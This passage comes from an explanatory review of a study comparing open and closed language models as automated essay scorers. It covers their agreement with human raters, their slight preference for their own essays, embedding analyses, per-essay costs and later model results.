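| People | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

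In 24 of the 25 cases, a model's essays got a higher average score than the human-written essays. The exception is Llama 3's score for Qwen's essays, which is far below what the other scorers gave them.

Self-preference is weak here. Only Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 scored their own essays highest. GPT-4 scored GPT-4o's highest, GPT-4o scored Llama 3's highest, and DeepSeek-R1 scored its own lowest among the models' essays. On average, models gave their own essays 0.684 and other models' essays 0.657, a difference of 0.027. Randomly reassigning which scorer counts as each writer's own produces a difference at least that large in about one arrangement in ten, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between the average marks for other models' essays and for people's essays is 0.143, about five times as large.

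That gap might mean that the models wrote better, that the scorers favor model prose, or that the two sets of essays answered different questions. The last possibility deserves more attention. About 84% of the human essays come from ASAP, which has only eight prompts. At ten essays per prompt, each model wrote about 80 essays for ASAP and nearly 1,460 for FCE. If the averages in the table are taken over all the essays, they mostly compare models answering Cambridge exam questions with American schoolchildren answering ASAP's. A fair comparison would first average each writer's marks within each prompt.

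No person marked the models' essays, so the table can't show whether they deserve higher marks than the human ones. It is better evidence that other models rate essays by the best open and closed writers about equally. Three scorers other than Llama 3 and GPT-4o (GPT-4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1) gave Llama 3's essays an average mark of 0.694 and GPT-4o's 0.692. It is unknown whether people would agree. The GRE raters put GPT-4o well above a Llama 3 model, but that model was much smaller than the one in this comparison.

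The researchers also compared the essays' content. They used BERT to turn each essay into a list of numbers, then used t-SNE to plot each list as a point on a flat map. The models' essays lay near one another and apart from the human ones. This is good evidence that the models' essays differ from people's. The map is less useful for judging which models are closest to each other, because t-SNE is designed to keep similar items together, and the distances between separate clusters carry little information. Some of the separation may again come from the different mix of prompts.

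### The cost

Oketch and colleagues ran nearly all the models through paid services and reported what this cost at January 2025 prices.

| | ASAP | FCE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $2,815 | $449 |
| GPT-4o | $577 | $110 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | $178 | $43 |
| GPT-3.5 | $116 | $27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $76 | $23 |
| Llama 3 70B | $75 | $14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | $30 | $12 |
| Llama 3 8B | $6 | $2 |

On ASAP, GPT-4 cost about 22 cents per essay and Llama 3 70B about 0.6 cents, which gives the headline ratio of 37. On FCE the ratio is 31. Elsewhere the paper gives the savings from Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 as 15 to 17 times, which matches none of the ratios in the table.

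GPT-4 is a favorable baseline for the open models. It dates from March 2023, and by January 2025 OpenAI was selling GPT-4o for about a fifth as much. When given examples, GPT-4o also agreed with the raters more closely than GPT-4 did on both corpora. Llama 3 70B was still about eight times cheaper than GPT-4o on ASAP.

A model's price also depends on more than whether it is open. GPT-3.5 cost less than Llama 3.1 405B on both corpora because Llama 3.1 is so large. Llama 3 70B cost two and a half times as much as Qwen 2.5 on ASAP, although they are nearly the same size. The researchers bought them from different services, whose pricing probably explains some of the gap.

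Running an open model locally removes the fee per essay but adds the cost of hardware and of staff to maintain it. The researchers ran only OLMo 2 this way and gave no cost for it. A local model also makes it easier to meet conditions on data, such as those Cambridge University Press & Assessment sets for FCE.

Choosing a model also means weighing price per essay against agreement. On ASAP, Llama 3 70B was much cheaper than GPT-4 and had better agreement, so the choice is easy. On FCE, only GPT-4 without examples had respectable agreement, and $449 for 2,466 answers may be less than the cost of having people correct a cheaper model's marks.

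### The same question with newer models

The checks support one part of the main conclusion. In early 2025, Llama 3 70B, given three marked examples, scored American school essays at least as well as GPT-4 did, for a small fraction of the price. The evidence doesn't support extending this result to learners of English, to Qwen 2.5 on both corpora, or to fairness between ethnic groups.

Later work with similar models also found that scoring from instructions was weak at the time. Mathew and colleagues found rather low agreement for GPT and Llama models without special training. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* reported more positive results for the best open-weight models, but it used ASAP 2.0, where a single rubric and scale make the task simpler.

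All the models in the comparison now have successors. In 2026 tests on the same eight ASAP prompts, with no marked examples, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an average QWK of 0.430 and Qwen3.7-Max 0.446, up from 0.179 and 0.185 for their predecessors in this study. The gain is large, though not all of it comes from the models, because the scoring instructions were different. Both models are still below the simple formula's 0.56.

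Prices have fallen too. At the rates in this study, marking 1,000 ASAP essays cost about $217 with GPT-4 and $5.80 with Llama 3 70B, though those totals may cover more than one round of marking. In November 2026, marking 1,000 ASAP 2.0 essays with Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, cost $0.29.

The comparison between open and closed models may now give the opposite result. In the small check on 50 ASAP 2.0 essays, two closed Claude models did much better than the best open-weight model. Repeating the study of Oketch and colleagues today would probably show a gap, but would need enough essays to measure it.
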